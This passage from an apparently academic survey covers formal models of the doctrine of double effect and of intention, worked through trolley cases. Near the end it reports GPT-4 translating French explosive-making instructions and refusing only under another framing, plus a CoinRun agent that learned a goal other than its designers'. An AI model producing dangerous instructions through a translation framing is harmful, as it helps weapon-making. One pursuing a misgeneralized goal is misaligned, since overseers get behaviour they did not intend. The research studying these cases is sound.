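A crash has priority over a run, which is how a body stops the train. None of these entries mentions intention or permission.

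The program then derives two relations between events. One event has another as a consequence if a chain of effects and preconditions leads from the first to the second and everything in the chain really happened. Prevention is harder to define, because it concerns something that did not happen. One event prevents another if it meets three conditions:

1. It ends a fluent that would have led to the other event, directly or through a chain of automatic events.
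2. The other event's remaining preconditions hold.
3. The other event never occurs.

Under the moral rules, which come last, an event is undesirable if it ends a fluent that the modeller has listed as a right, which here is being alive. Crashes are therefore undesirable, while throwing a switch and pushing are neutral. An action is impermissible if one of its consequences is undesirable and prevents another undesirable event. Three similar rules cover the other ways of reaching a good effect through a bad one, such as preventing one good thing to bring about another.

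The two runs go as follows:

| Time | The agent throws the switch | The agent pushes the man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the train moves to side section 0 | the man lands on main section 2 and the train runs to main section 1 |
| 1 | it runs to side section 1 | it runs to main section 2 |
| 2 | it runs to side section 2 | it hits the man and stops |
| 3 | it runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | it hits the one person there and stops | |
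| What prevents the crash with the five | the switch | the crash with the man |
| Verdict | permissible | impermissible |

Throwing the switch takes the train off main section 0. From there it would have run through sections 1, 2 and 3 and hit the five on section 4, so the switch prevents that crash. The death comes four steps later, as a result of the same diversion, when the train crashes on side section 3. That crash ends the train's presence on the section, but no rule leads from the side track back to the main one, so the crash prevents no other harm.

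The push, by contrast, does not itself end any of the conditions that lead the train to the five. The train continues until it hits the man on main section 2. That crash ends the train's presence on section 2, from which it would have reached section 4, so the program records the crash with the man as preventing the crash with the five. Since the crash with the man is undesirable and results from the push, the rule about means applies.

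The program compares the number of people involved in each crash only in a separate rule on proportionality. If five people stood on the side track and one on the main track, the program would forbid the switch.

A program like this has many more places for mistakes than two equations do. In the published record of the switch run, the train also runs forward along the main track at time 0, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. The copy on the main track then disappears, because another event takes precedence over its next run and the train's position lasts for only one time point. This doesn't affect the verdict in the case as it stands, but if somebody were standing on main section 1, then under the printed rules the copy would crash into them, even though the agent had diverted the train.

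Berreby and colleagues also merge two of the traditional conditions. They hold that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so one set of rules covers both. The bystander with a grudge against the workman therefore passes their test, although he fails HERA's second clause, because his grudge does not affect what happens on the track.

### Whether the program needs counterfactuals

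Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that this version of the event calculus cannot express counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. They doubt that it can capture the causal questions that moral responsibility depends on. In their paper on action plans, Lindner and colleagues similarly object that the program identifies causes by the form of its rules.

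Berreby and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that structural equations do not distinguish a lasting condition from an event, or an action from an omission. They also point out that a record of what actually happened easily resolves the case of Suzy and Billy, because it shows whose rock hit the bottle. For prevention, they rely on the condition that the other preconditions hold, which they say guarantees that the prevented event would otherwise have happened.

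That guarantee fails if a buffer on main section 3 would have stopped the train before it reached the five. Pushing the man is then pointless, but under the rules of the 2015 program his death still counts as preventing theirs, because the definition checks whether the five are on section 4 but not whether the train could have got there. A but-for test gives the right answer, since the five would have lived whether or not the train hit him.

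Both programs would forbid this push, but for different reasons. The event calculus program would report that the agent used the man as a means. HERA would find no rescue that his death could be a means to. It would instead report that the fifth clause fails, because the only effect of the push is worth −1. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted a robot to explain its refusal.

Three years later, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) added counterfactuals in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*. They still trace causes, but they also rerun the scenario with one decision reversed. They also add omissions, which occur when an agent could have performed an action but did not. An omission's causal effects are the opposite of the action's. Leaving the switch alone therefore counts as keeping the train on the main track, so a bystander who does nothing causes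 the five deaths.

Their program distinguishes four causal relations. An event can cause or prevent an automatic event, such as a crash. It can only enable or exclude another agent's decision, since that agent still has a choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm.

Once the program has found a relation of this kind, it can ask four questions about it. Applied to the push, which Berreby and colleagues do not discuss in this paper, they come out like this:

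| Question | Answer for the push and the survival of the five |
|---|---|
| Would the result have been different if only this decision had been reversed? | yes, the train would have hit the five |
| Was this decision the only way to get the result? | no, if the agent could also have thrown the switch |
| Would the result have come about anyway, whatever anybody did? | no |
| Did this decision make the result unavoidable? | yes, since nobody can move the man or restart the train |

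If section 3 has a buffer, the five would have survived without the push, so the 2018 program finds that the push saved nobody. This answers part of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's objection. However, the program reverses only actions and omissions, never automatic events such as the train hitting the man. It can test whether the five would have died if the agent had not pushed, but not whether they would have died if the agent had pushed and the train had not hit the man. The means clause requires the second test, so the program still relies on the form of its rules to link the man's death to the rescue.

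Sarmiento and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier papers, think adding more counterfactuals would be a mistake. They want an account of causation that uses only what actually happened, and they object that Halpern and Pearl's method sets variables to values the physical situation could not produce. They formalise the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it.

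The NESS test works well for the case of two polluting factories, but their version of it works poorly for the footbridge case. In their logic, the cause of a lasting fact is the event that last made it true. The five were alive before the story began and no later event made them alive, so the program would trace their survival to an event before time 0. Neither the push nor the man's death would be among the causes of their survival, so a means clause that relied on this test would not forbid the push.

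The program lacks a relation of prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues leave for future work, although they say it seems indispensable for ethical reasoning. Prevention is also the hardest relation to define without counterfactuals, because preventing a crash means stopping something that would otherwise have happened.

### Means to an end in a plan

A robot that carries out a whole plan raises a further difficulty, because the same harm can appear at several points in the plan. In Lindner and colleagues' short planning version of the footbridge case, the man is either on the bridge or dead on the track. At time 1 the tram advances, and the five die if the man is still on the bridge. The agent's goal is for the five to survive.

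To decide whether a harm is a means, the program removes the harm from the effects of the actions but keeps the actions in the plan. A fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal but would not if some set of its actions no longer produced that fact. If the push no longer left the man dead on the track, he would stay on the bridge and the tram would kill the five, so his death is a means. In the switch case, the five would live even if the tram did not kill the man on the side track, so his death is not a means.

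The phrase "some set of actions" covers two awkward cases. In one, a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Deleting the illumination from either action alone makes no difference, because the other still lights the room. The program has to delete it from both to detect that the lit room was the means.

Lindner and colleagues have the program try every combination of deletions, because deleting the fact everywhere doesn't always work. Suppose a plan twice presses a button that switches a light between on and off. Deleting both presses leaves the light as it would have been, but deleting only one changes it.

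Their definition still deletes only one kind of fact at a time. If the plan is to push two heavy men and each man's death is a separate fact, neither death counts as a means, which is the same problem as in the two-equation model. The modeller can avoid this by using a single fact, "there is a body on the track", for both men, just as illumination is a single fact for the candle and the electric light.

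Deleting a harm from a plan is different from deleting the action that causes it. Because of this difference, a rule against all harm can, surprisingly, permit a plan that a rule against harmful means forbids. Lindner and colleagues construct such a plan. Their example is abstract, but a door with two dials has the same structure. The door opens if the dials match, and setting the second dial to 1 hurts somebody. Both dials start at 0. The agent turns both to 1, and the door opens. If the agent had left them alone, the door would also have opened, and some outside event would then have turned the second dial to 1 anyway.

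The agent could not have avoided this harm by doing nothing, so the do-no-harm principle permits the plan. But if we keep the first dial's turn and delete the second's, the dials no longer match and the door stays shut. The harm was a means, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the plan.

For plans, double effect again has five conditions, and the push fails two of them. It fails the first because Lindner and colleagues give pushing itself a utility of −1. Berreby and colleagues had treated pushing as neutral because, unlike lying or stealing, it is not wrong in itself, although pushing somebody off a bridge is. The push is forbidden here under either choice. The choice would matter if the man had a parachute and landed safely beside the track, because a utility of −1 would make the first condition forbid the push even though it harmed nobody.

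The planning version's fifth condition also differs from HERA's, because it adds up the utility of everything true at the end of the plan, whereas HERA counts only what the act causes. Suppose the modeller includes a variable for ten people who die that day in an unrelated accident, with a utility of −10. Pulling the lever in the switch case then ends in a state worth −1 + 5 − 10 = −6, so the planning version forbids it. HERA leaves out the accident, so its total is 4 and it permits the act.

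Trying every combination of deletions takes time. If a harm appears among the effects of *k* actions, there are 2*ᵏ* combinations. The footbridge plan has one such action, but a plan with 30 of them has more than a billion combinations. Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan against each principle:

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|
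| Deontological | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof that a plan is impermissible is a set of deletions after which the goal fails, and a program can check such a set quickly once somebody has found it. To show that a plan is permissible, the program must rule out all such sets. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, so no program can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using modest memory but perhaps enormous time. It includes all of co-NP, and most computer scientists expect it to be larger.

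The utilitarian principle is in the harder class because checking it means comparing the plan with every state that any other plan could reach. Checking double effect involves only variations on the plan itself, so a robot that follows it doesn't have to search for a better plan. The deontological check is easy because the modeller has already done the hard part by assigning a utility to each action, and the program only has to read those values.

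These are worst-case results for plans of any length. The trolley cases have one action and two or three facts, so the program can check every principle at once.

### What the act targets

The means clause is supposed to explain why people judge the switch and the push differently, but the two cases also differ in what the agent acts on. The bystander at the switch acts on the trolley, whereas the agent on the footbridge acts on a person. *Throwing a bomb on a person* (Waldmann, 2007) reports two experiments on this difference. People were more likely to make utilitarian judgements when the act changed the path of the threat than when it changed the path of a potential victim.

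In 2010, Waldmann and Alex Wiegmann developed the idea into a double causal contrast theory, which holds that people make two comparisons between acting and not acting. They compare the total number of victims, and they compare what happens to the act's target or, if the target is a threat, what harm the threat does.

| Case | Deaths overall if the agent acts, and if not | Target | What happens to or because of the target if the agent acts, and if not |
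|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1, 5 | the trolley | it kills 1, it kills 5 |
| Footbridge | 1, 5 | the man | he dies, he lives |
| Loop | 1, 5 | the trolley | it kills 1, it kills 5 |

In the switch case both comparisons favour acting. In the footbridge case they conflict, because the comparison for the man leaves out the five people down the track. Waldmann called this neglect "intervention myopia".

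A program could combine the two comparisons by giving the second a weight *w*. Throwing the switch saves four lives overall and makes the trolley kill four fewer people, for a score of 4 + 4*w*. The push also saves four lives overall but kills the one person it targets, for a score of 4 − *w*. If *w* is above 4, the program permits the switch and forbids the push, which no single penalty for killing could do. Like the penalties, though, the weight still permits the push if it would save enough lives.

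The program would need information about what the act targets, which the two-equation models do not contain. Both models set *c*₁ := *a*₁, whether the agent moves a trolley or a man. In Berreby and colleagues' description of the track, the listed effects of the switch concern the train's position and the listed effect of the push concerns the man's position, so a program could identify the target from the action's immediate effects.

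The double contrast and the means clause give the same verdicts on the switch and the footbridge, so we cannot use those cases to tell which better describes how people think. They differ when a man is standing in front of an emergency brake and the agent can reach it only by shoving him aside, which makes him fall to his death well away from the track. His death does not help stop the trolley, since the agent could pull the brake even if he survived the fall, so the fourth clause holds and double effect permits the shove. But the agent's act targets the man, who dies if the agent acts and lives if not, so the double contrast theory predicts that people will object to the shove more than to throwing the switch.

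If the death in the loop case counts as a means, the means clause groups the loop with the footbridge, whereas the double contrast theory groups it with the switch. In Awad and colleagues' survey, support for acting fell by 9 points between the switch and the loop and by another 21 between the loop and the footbridge. Support should have stayed the same between the switch and the loop if only the target mattered, and between the loop and the footbridge if only the means mattered.

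The larger fall fits Waldmann's emphasis on the target, but it is weak evidence for that view because the survey did not separate physical contact from the choice of target. An agent on the footbridge has to push the man he kills, while an agent at the loop only throws a switch. The smaller fall suggests that people give some weight to whether a death is used as a means, even when nobody touches the victim.

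## Intention as what the agent would otherwise have done

In HERA, the modeller lists the agent's intentions by hand, as Lindner and colleagues do for the bystander at the switch. The modeller also supplies the intentions in Juno, the reimplementation that Dennis and Fisher describe. Such a list suits software whose designers wrote its goals into the code. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that anyone can read the intentions of such a program directly, whereas a system that has learned to act from data contains no list to read. A human bystander at the switch has no readable list of intentions either.

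The alternative is to derive the agent's intentions from the equations and the agent's utilities, by asking what the agent would have done if some outcomes had already been settled.

### Fixing an outcome and choosing again

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that someone who acts for the sake of a result would not bother if the act made no difference to it. Suppose the agent does *a*. The modeller imagines that he does some alternative *a*′ instead, while an intervention gives a set of outcomes *O* the values *o* that they would have had under *a*. She then checks whether

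*u*(*a*) ≤ max *u*(*a*′, *O* = *o*)

where *a*′ ranges over the reference set, REF(*a*), which contains the alternatives she has chosen for the comparison. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in *O* if this inequality holds for *O* and fails for every smaller part of *O*, including the empty set. If the results of an act are uncertain, expected utilities replace the utilities on both sides.

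In the switch case the only alternative to throwing the switch is doing nothing. With utility as minus the number of deaths, throwing it scores −1, and doing nothing scores as follows:

| What the modeller fixes | Who dies if the agent does nothing | Utility | At least as good as −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the five | −5 | no |
| the five survive | nobody | 0 | yes |
| the one dies | all six | −6 | no |
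| both | the one | −1 | yes |

If the five were safe anyway, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch, so he intends to save them. If the workman were going to die anyway, the agent would still have every reason to throw it, so he does not intend the death. Fixing both outcomes also passes the test, but the death is unnecessary because fixing the five's survival passes on its own. HERA's survival values of +1 for the workman and +5 for the five change the scores but not the result. Throwing the switch scores 4, compared with 6 for doing nothing if the five are safe anyway and −6 for doing nothing if the workman dies anyway.

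The requirement about smaller sets must cover every smaller set. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates it to cover only those that contain the outcome in question. Under that wording, a modeller asking about the workman's death would compare the last row of the table with the row above it and would not consider the rescue on its own. The last row would then count as minimal, and the bystander would count as intending to kill the workman.

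In the two-equation model of the footbridge case, the five survive exactly when the man dies. If the modeller fixes his death and the agent does not push, the five live and the utility is −1, the same as for pushing. The agent therefore intends the death, so the second clause of double effect fails, and the modeller doesn't have to list the death as intended. The method also reveals an omission in HERA's example of the robot that lies to Mr Smith about the junkyard. Lindner and colleagues list only his health as the intended consequence. But if Mr Smith already had the false belief, the robot could get the same total of 4 without lying, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test it intends the false belief too.

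For acts that could turn out in several ways, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends a particular result only if he considers it possible and no other result he considers possible is better. Suppose a doctor removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death, because he thought the patient might survive and that result was better. The condition makes no difference to throwing the switch, which has only one possible result.

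### Reasons that work together

An agent may have several reasons for an act and still go ahead if any one of them disappeared. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. A test that treated only one death at a time as inevitable would therefore imply that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would get 100 without the bomb, as much as he gets by planting it, so he intends both deaths.

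The same reasoning applies to a bystander who has a grudge against the workman. Suppose the workman's death is worth +2 to him, while the five deaths are still worth −5. Throwing the switch scores 2. Doing nothing scores 0 if the five would be safe anyway, −3 if the workman would die anyway, and 2 if both would happen anyway. It matches the score for throwing the switch only in the last case, so he intends both the rescue and the death. The modeller writes the grudge into the utilities, whereas in HERA she had to write it into the list of intentions.

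Even a slight dislike of the victim is enough to make the death intended. If the death is worth only +0.1 to this man, then with the five already safe, throwing the switch scores 0.1 and doing nothing scores 0. The death therefore still belongs to the minimal set, although he would have saved the five without it. If walking to the switch lowers his score by 0.2, however, throwing it scores −0.1, and he intends only the rescue. A modeller who leaves out such small burdens, as most do, may reach a different verdict on his motives from one who includes them.

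Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a variant of the switch case in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. They report that the agent who pulls the lever now intends both to kill him and to save the five. They give no figures, but counting deaths confirms the result. Throwing the switch again scores −1:

| What the modeller fixes | Who dies if the agent does nothing | Utility |
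|---|---|---|
| nothing | the five and the ten | −15 |
| the five survive | the ten | −10 |
| the man dies | the man and the five | −6 |
| the five survive and the man dies | the man | −1 |

Only the last row matches throwing the switch, so the agent intends both outcomes, even if he bears the man no ill will. If there were one potential victim instead of ten, doing nothing while the five are safe would score −1, and he would not intend the death. If there were two, it would score −2, and he would intend it.

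Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this the desired result, and it seems right as an account of what the agent is trying to do. But it has an awkward consequence for the principle of double effect. The principle permits the bystander to divert the trolley onto an innocent workman to save five people. If the man is instead about to commit a massacre, the principle forbids diverting the trolley, even though this would save fifteen, because the agent now intends his death as a means of preventing the massacre. Someone who thinks that people may kill in defence of others needs an exception for attackers, or a different value for an attacker's death, rather than a denial that the agent intends the death.

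### Which alternatives count

If the agent has only two options, the reference set can contain only the one it didn't take, but with three or more, the modeller has to choose which alternatives to include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the obvious choice, including all of them, can give wrong results.

Their example is Daniel, a philanthropist who gets one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses one for the overhead of running any programme:

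| Option | Schools | Clinics | Overhead | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1, which gives him 8. If the reference set contains both programme 2 and doing nothing, and the modeller fixes the five schools, programme 2 gives him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than programme 1 does. If she fixes the four clinics instead, programme 2 gives him 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, which is less. He therefore intends to support the schools but not the clinics, although he cares about both equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, fixing the schools gives him 5 and fixing the clinics gives him 4. Doing nothing is at least as good as programme 1 only if she fixes both, which gives him 9, so he intends to support both.

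Doing nothing isn't always the right comparison either. Suppose an agent can save either Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or George, which won't. Each life saved adds 10 to his score, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1 for time and trouble. Saving Tom and Jim scores 8.5 and saving George scores 9, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, since doing nothing with George already safe would score 10, more than the 9 he gets. But if the modeller also compares his choice with saving Tom and Jim and fixes the shoes as intact, that rescue scores 19, so he also intends to keep his shoes clean, which most of us would want to say about him.

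Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including options that are appropriate from some relevant viewpoint, such as the cheapest option, the one other people expected, or the one society regards as moral. They accept that people may disagree about which options these are. In the shoes example, the modeller includes the rescue of Tom and Jim because she thinks the agent ought to have chosen it, and the program finds the selfish motive only once that option is included. As with McGrath's view of omissions, the model already contains a moral judgement before the moral principle is applied.

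The choice of reference set matters at the switch as soon as there is a third option. Suppose the bystander could also have braked the trolley before it reached anybody, but throws the switch anyway. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save the five. If it also includes braking, then braking scores 0 and throwing the switch scores −1 before the modeller fixes anything. The empty set therefore passes the test, and no larger set can be minimal. By this definition the bystander intends to affect nothing, whereas an onlooker would probably conclude that he wanted the workman dead. The definition gives this result because it assumes that agents maximise utility, and the bystander did not.

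### Working back from the act to the motive

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, represents trolley cases as influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with nodes for the agent's decisions, states of the world and utilities. Solving a diagram gives the policy with the highest expected utility. The agent's intention is a smallest set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal would change that policy. If we remove the nodes for the five people, the agent no longer has a reason to throw the switch, because the model slightly penalises departing from the default. If we remove the nodes for the workman, the agent still throws it. The 2018 definition, which shares an author with this one, gives the same answers in the standard cases, but it fixes outcomes instead of removing nodes and lets the modeller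 choose the reference set.

Because the solution covers a whole policy, an intention can include later acts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues invented a case in which one person stands on the main track and five stand on a side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty branch. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley toward the five. In the model, she already intends to throw the second switch and so save all six. The researchers expected people to find her first act permissible, but they did not test this.

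An onlooker doesn't know an agent's utilities, so the model starts with assumptions about people in general and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent does. In the version Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report, there is a 10% chance that an agent wants as many deaths as possible. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. There is a 55% chance that he follows a norm of favouring loved ones, and if he does, his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers.

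The inference is simpler without the random noise that the model adds to each valuation, and with only strangers on the tracks. An agent who diverts the trolley from five people onto one could be an ordinary person saving lives or someone with a grudge against the one. On these assumptions, the probability that he wants the one dead is 5%. An ordinary person would never divert the trolley from one stranger onto five, so an agent who does that must want the five dead. The noise weakens this contrast because it lets an ordinary agent misjudge what is at stake.

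To test the model, the researchers recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person, which gave 11 set-ups. Participants judged, yes or no, whether Hank's act was morally permissible, whether he threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count.

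More participants judged Hank's act permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They were less likely to permit killing his brother than killing a stranger to save the same number of people. They were less willing to let Hank save his brother as the number of strangers on the side track rose from one to five. In every set-up, more participants thought that Hank acted in order to save than in order to kill. They were most likely to say he meant to kill when the act saved no lives on balance or when it sent the trolley towards his brother. They inferred that Hank put loved ones first if he saved his brother, and that he valued all lives equally if he killed his brother.

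The model predicts permissibility from the probability that the agent intended harm, weighted 0.8, and the net number of lives saved, weighted 0.2. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at *R* = 0.97, or 0.95 for a simpler version with three free parameters instead of five. The fit is very close, but 11 set-ups are too few to test a five-parameter model severely, and a correlation with averages does not show how any individual reasons.

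The experiment also tests less of the theory than the correlation might suggest. All 11 set-ups use the plain side track, where a death never helps anyone on the main track. They differ in how many people are on each track and who they are, and so in what the act reveals about Hank's desires. The results are good evidence that people infer desires from acts and consider them when judging permissibility, but they provide no evidence about whether people use the counterfactual test to separate means from side effects. On that question, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people judge the loop case less permissible than the switch case.

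### Agents who do not choose the best option

Hank's observers assume that he did what he thought best by his own standards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same assumption, and count an act as intentional only if no other available act had a higher expected utility. This condition fits some awkward cases well. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, and is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but given what he believed, hitting a pedestrian was worse for him than not hitting one, so he did not hit the pedestrian intentionally.

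The assumption works less well for a bystander who believes he should throw the switch but cannot bring himself to kill anyone. If his utilities depend only on the number of deaths, doing nothing has a utility of −5 and throwing the switch −1, so his doing nothing counts as unintentional and he intends no outcome by it. That would be a fair description of someone who froze, but this bystander decided to do nothing.

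A modeller can restore the assumption by giving him a personal cost of 6 for killing. Throwing the switch now scores −7 and doing nothing −5, so he does what is best by his own utilities. What he intends depends on whether she attaches the cost to the workman's death or to the act of throwing the switch. If she attaches it to the death, throwing the switch with the workman safe would score 0, so he intends to keep the workman alive. If she attaches it to the act, the same calculation gives −6, which is worse than −5. No way of fixing the outcomes would then make him throw the switch, so he intends none of them. The second model could describe someone who thinks the act is wrong whatever follows from it, but the man behaves the same way under both.

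Almost any single act is the best one under some utility function, so a modeller who chooses the utilities to fit the act is stipulating the intention, just as one who writes a list is. But utilities also predict what the agent would do in other situations, which HERA's list does not. For example, a well-meaning bystander and one with a grudge against the person on the side track both throw the switch when five people are on the main track. If the five step off in time, only the one with the grudge still throws it.

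Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves acknowledge that people do not have complete utility functions, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule for decisions. Ashton adds that the definition requires utilities for situations that make no sense, such as an insurer paying for a plane that never exploded.

### Side effects that are certain

Ashton's plane comes from a standard example in English criminal law. A man puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die but not caring whether they do. Ashton assigns a utility of 100 to the insurance money, 1 to a day's shopping instead of the bombing, and some negative number to the deaths. If the insurance money were guaranteed, the owner would go shopping, so he intends to collect the money. He does not intend the deaths under either the 2015 or the 2018 definition.

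In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill, even if killing was not his purpose, if he knew that death was virtually certain to result from what he did. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton adds it to the formal definitions with a threshold *C*. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above *C*, either given the act or given that the act achieves its purpose. The second condition covers a bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of going off, because the deaths are unlikely but certain if the owner achieves his purpose.

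This definition needs no utilities, which makes it easier to apply to a machine. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) argues that it also matters more for machines, since an algorithm is more likely to do something criminal as a side effect of pursuing its goal than to aim at a crime. But the definition cannot replace intention in double effect. The workman's death is certain once the bystander throws the switch, so the bystander obliquely intends it, and a ban on obliquely intended harm would forbid him to act. The bomber and the bystander have the same kind of intention towards the people they kill but differ in their reasons for acting, which double effect considers in its fifth clause. Ashton likewise turns to double effect and the legal defence of necessity, both outside the theory of intent, to excuse a surgeon who must injure a patient to save him.

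*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a work of philosophical logic, instead uses a narrower definition, under which an agent intends something only if her plan guarantees it and it is part of the question she is trying to decide. A bystander who never considered whether anyone was on the side track would not intend the workman's death, even if it was certain.

### Intentions read from behaviour

More recent definitions try to do without a list of intentions or a known utility function. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare what an agent does with the best and worst ways of bringing an event about. If *P* is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and *P*max and *P*min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give it, the intention quotient is

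(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

A quotient near 1 is evidence that the agent was trying to bring the event about, provided that the scope of agency, *P*max − *P*min, is large enough for the agent's choices to have mattered.

One test of this method used a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too small to support a conclusion. The program then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 versions of the scene, the quotient averaged 0.86 and the scope 0.52, which passed the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 for evidence of intentional behaviour. Another car scored 0.14, evidence that it was not trying to hit anyone, and a third scored 0.53, which remained inconclusive after 100 versions. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the same approach.

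In the switch case, the quotient cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect. Throwing the switch raises the probability of the workman's death from 0 to 1, the most any policy could raise it, so the quotient and the scope are both 1. Those values would be the strongest possible evidence that the bystander was trying to kill him, but both are also 1 for saving the five. Swapping the workman and the five would help tell the aim from the side effect. A bystander who wanted to save lives would then leave the switch alone, and his quotient for killing whoever is on the side track would fall to 0.

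Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the counterfactual test but repair the 2018 definition. They object to its condition that an intended result must be the best one possible, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) had extended to situations with several agents. Their example is an algorithm that chooses videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm, but the algorithm cannot influence whether this happens. Under the 2018 definition, the user's watching counts as intended only when he falls asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference to it. Under their definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch when its choice of video keeps him watching.

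Under this definition, nobody intentionally causes an outcome that he believes would have happened whatever he did. This is sensible for the sleeping user, but less so for the assassin who knows that a backup will poison the drink if he does not. Because he believes the victim will die anyway, he does not count as intentionally causing the death, even if he took the job because he wanted the man dead.

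Ward and colleagues also offer a version for agents whose utilities are unknown. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, it intended that outcome. In the trolley problem, the observer could tell a robot that the five have already left the track and see whether it still throws the switch, then repeat the test, telling it instead that the workman is already dead. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition based on utilities if the agent always responds to changes in the best way and changes its policy whenever the alternative is at least as good.

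One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. The designers of the first agent wanted it to collect coins, but it had learned to do something else. This is a problem for proposals that infer a machine's purpose from its design. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal proposal, treats the objective a system was built to optimise as evidence of intent, much as courts infer a company's intent from its policies.

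The behavioural test is difficult to apply to language models because they respond to every detail of a prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to get a user to say "banana". As the definition predicts, it stopped hinting once the user had said the word but carried on if he said "apple". In another trial, it translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the prompt added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made the model recognise the text, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to hold fixed. Likewise, a robot told that the workman is already dead might treat the situation as a crime scene.

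*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. We can usually guess what an animal wants, and so work out from its behaviour what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) attributes intentions more readily, even to agents that learn by reward and never plan. It relies on the legal philosopher Duff's account, under which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Reward could stand in for wanting, and a learned preference for one act over another could stand in for belief, although the paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

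## The loop case and the choice of variables

In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the man on the side track and stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their test for intention to two models of this case. The tracks, options and deaths are the same in both models, but the agent intends to kill the man in only one.

### With and without a separate hit

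One model has a variable for the collision. *TH* is 1 if the trolley hits the man on the side track, *D* is 1 if he dies, and *TS* is 1 if the trolley stops before it reaches the five. With *A* = 1 for pulling the lever, the equations are:

*TH* = *A*

*D* = *TH*

*TS* = *TH*

The merged model leaves out the hit, so the death itself stops the trolley:

*D* = *A*

*TS* = *D*

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no figures, but counting deaths is enough. If the man's death costs 1 and the deaths of the five cost 5, pulling the lever scores −1 in both models. The agent intends whatever outcomes would, if already settled, make doing nothing at least as good as that:

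| What the modeller fixes | Doing nothing, separate hit | Doing nothing, merged |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −5 | −5 |
| the trolley stops | 0 | 0 |
| the trolley hits the man | −1 | no such variable |
| the man dies | −6 | −1 |

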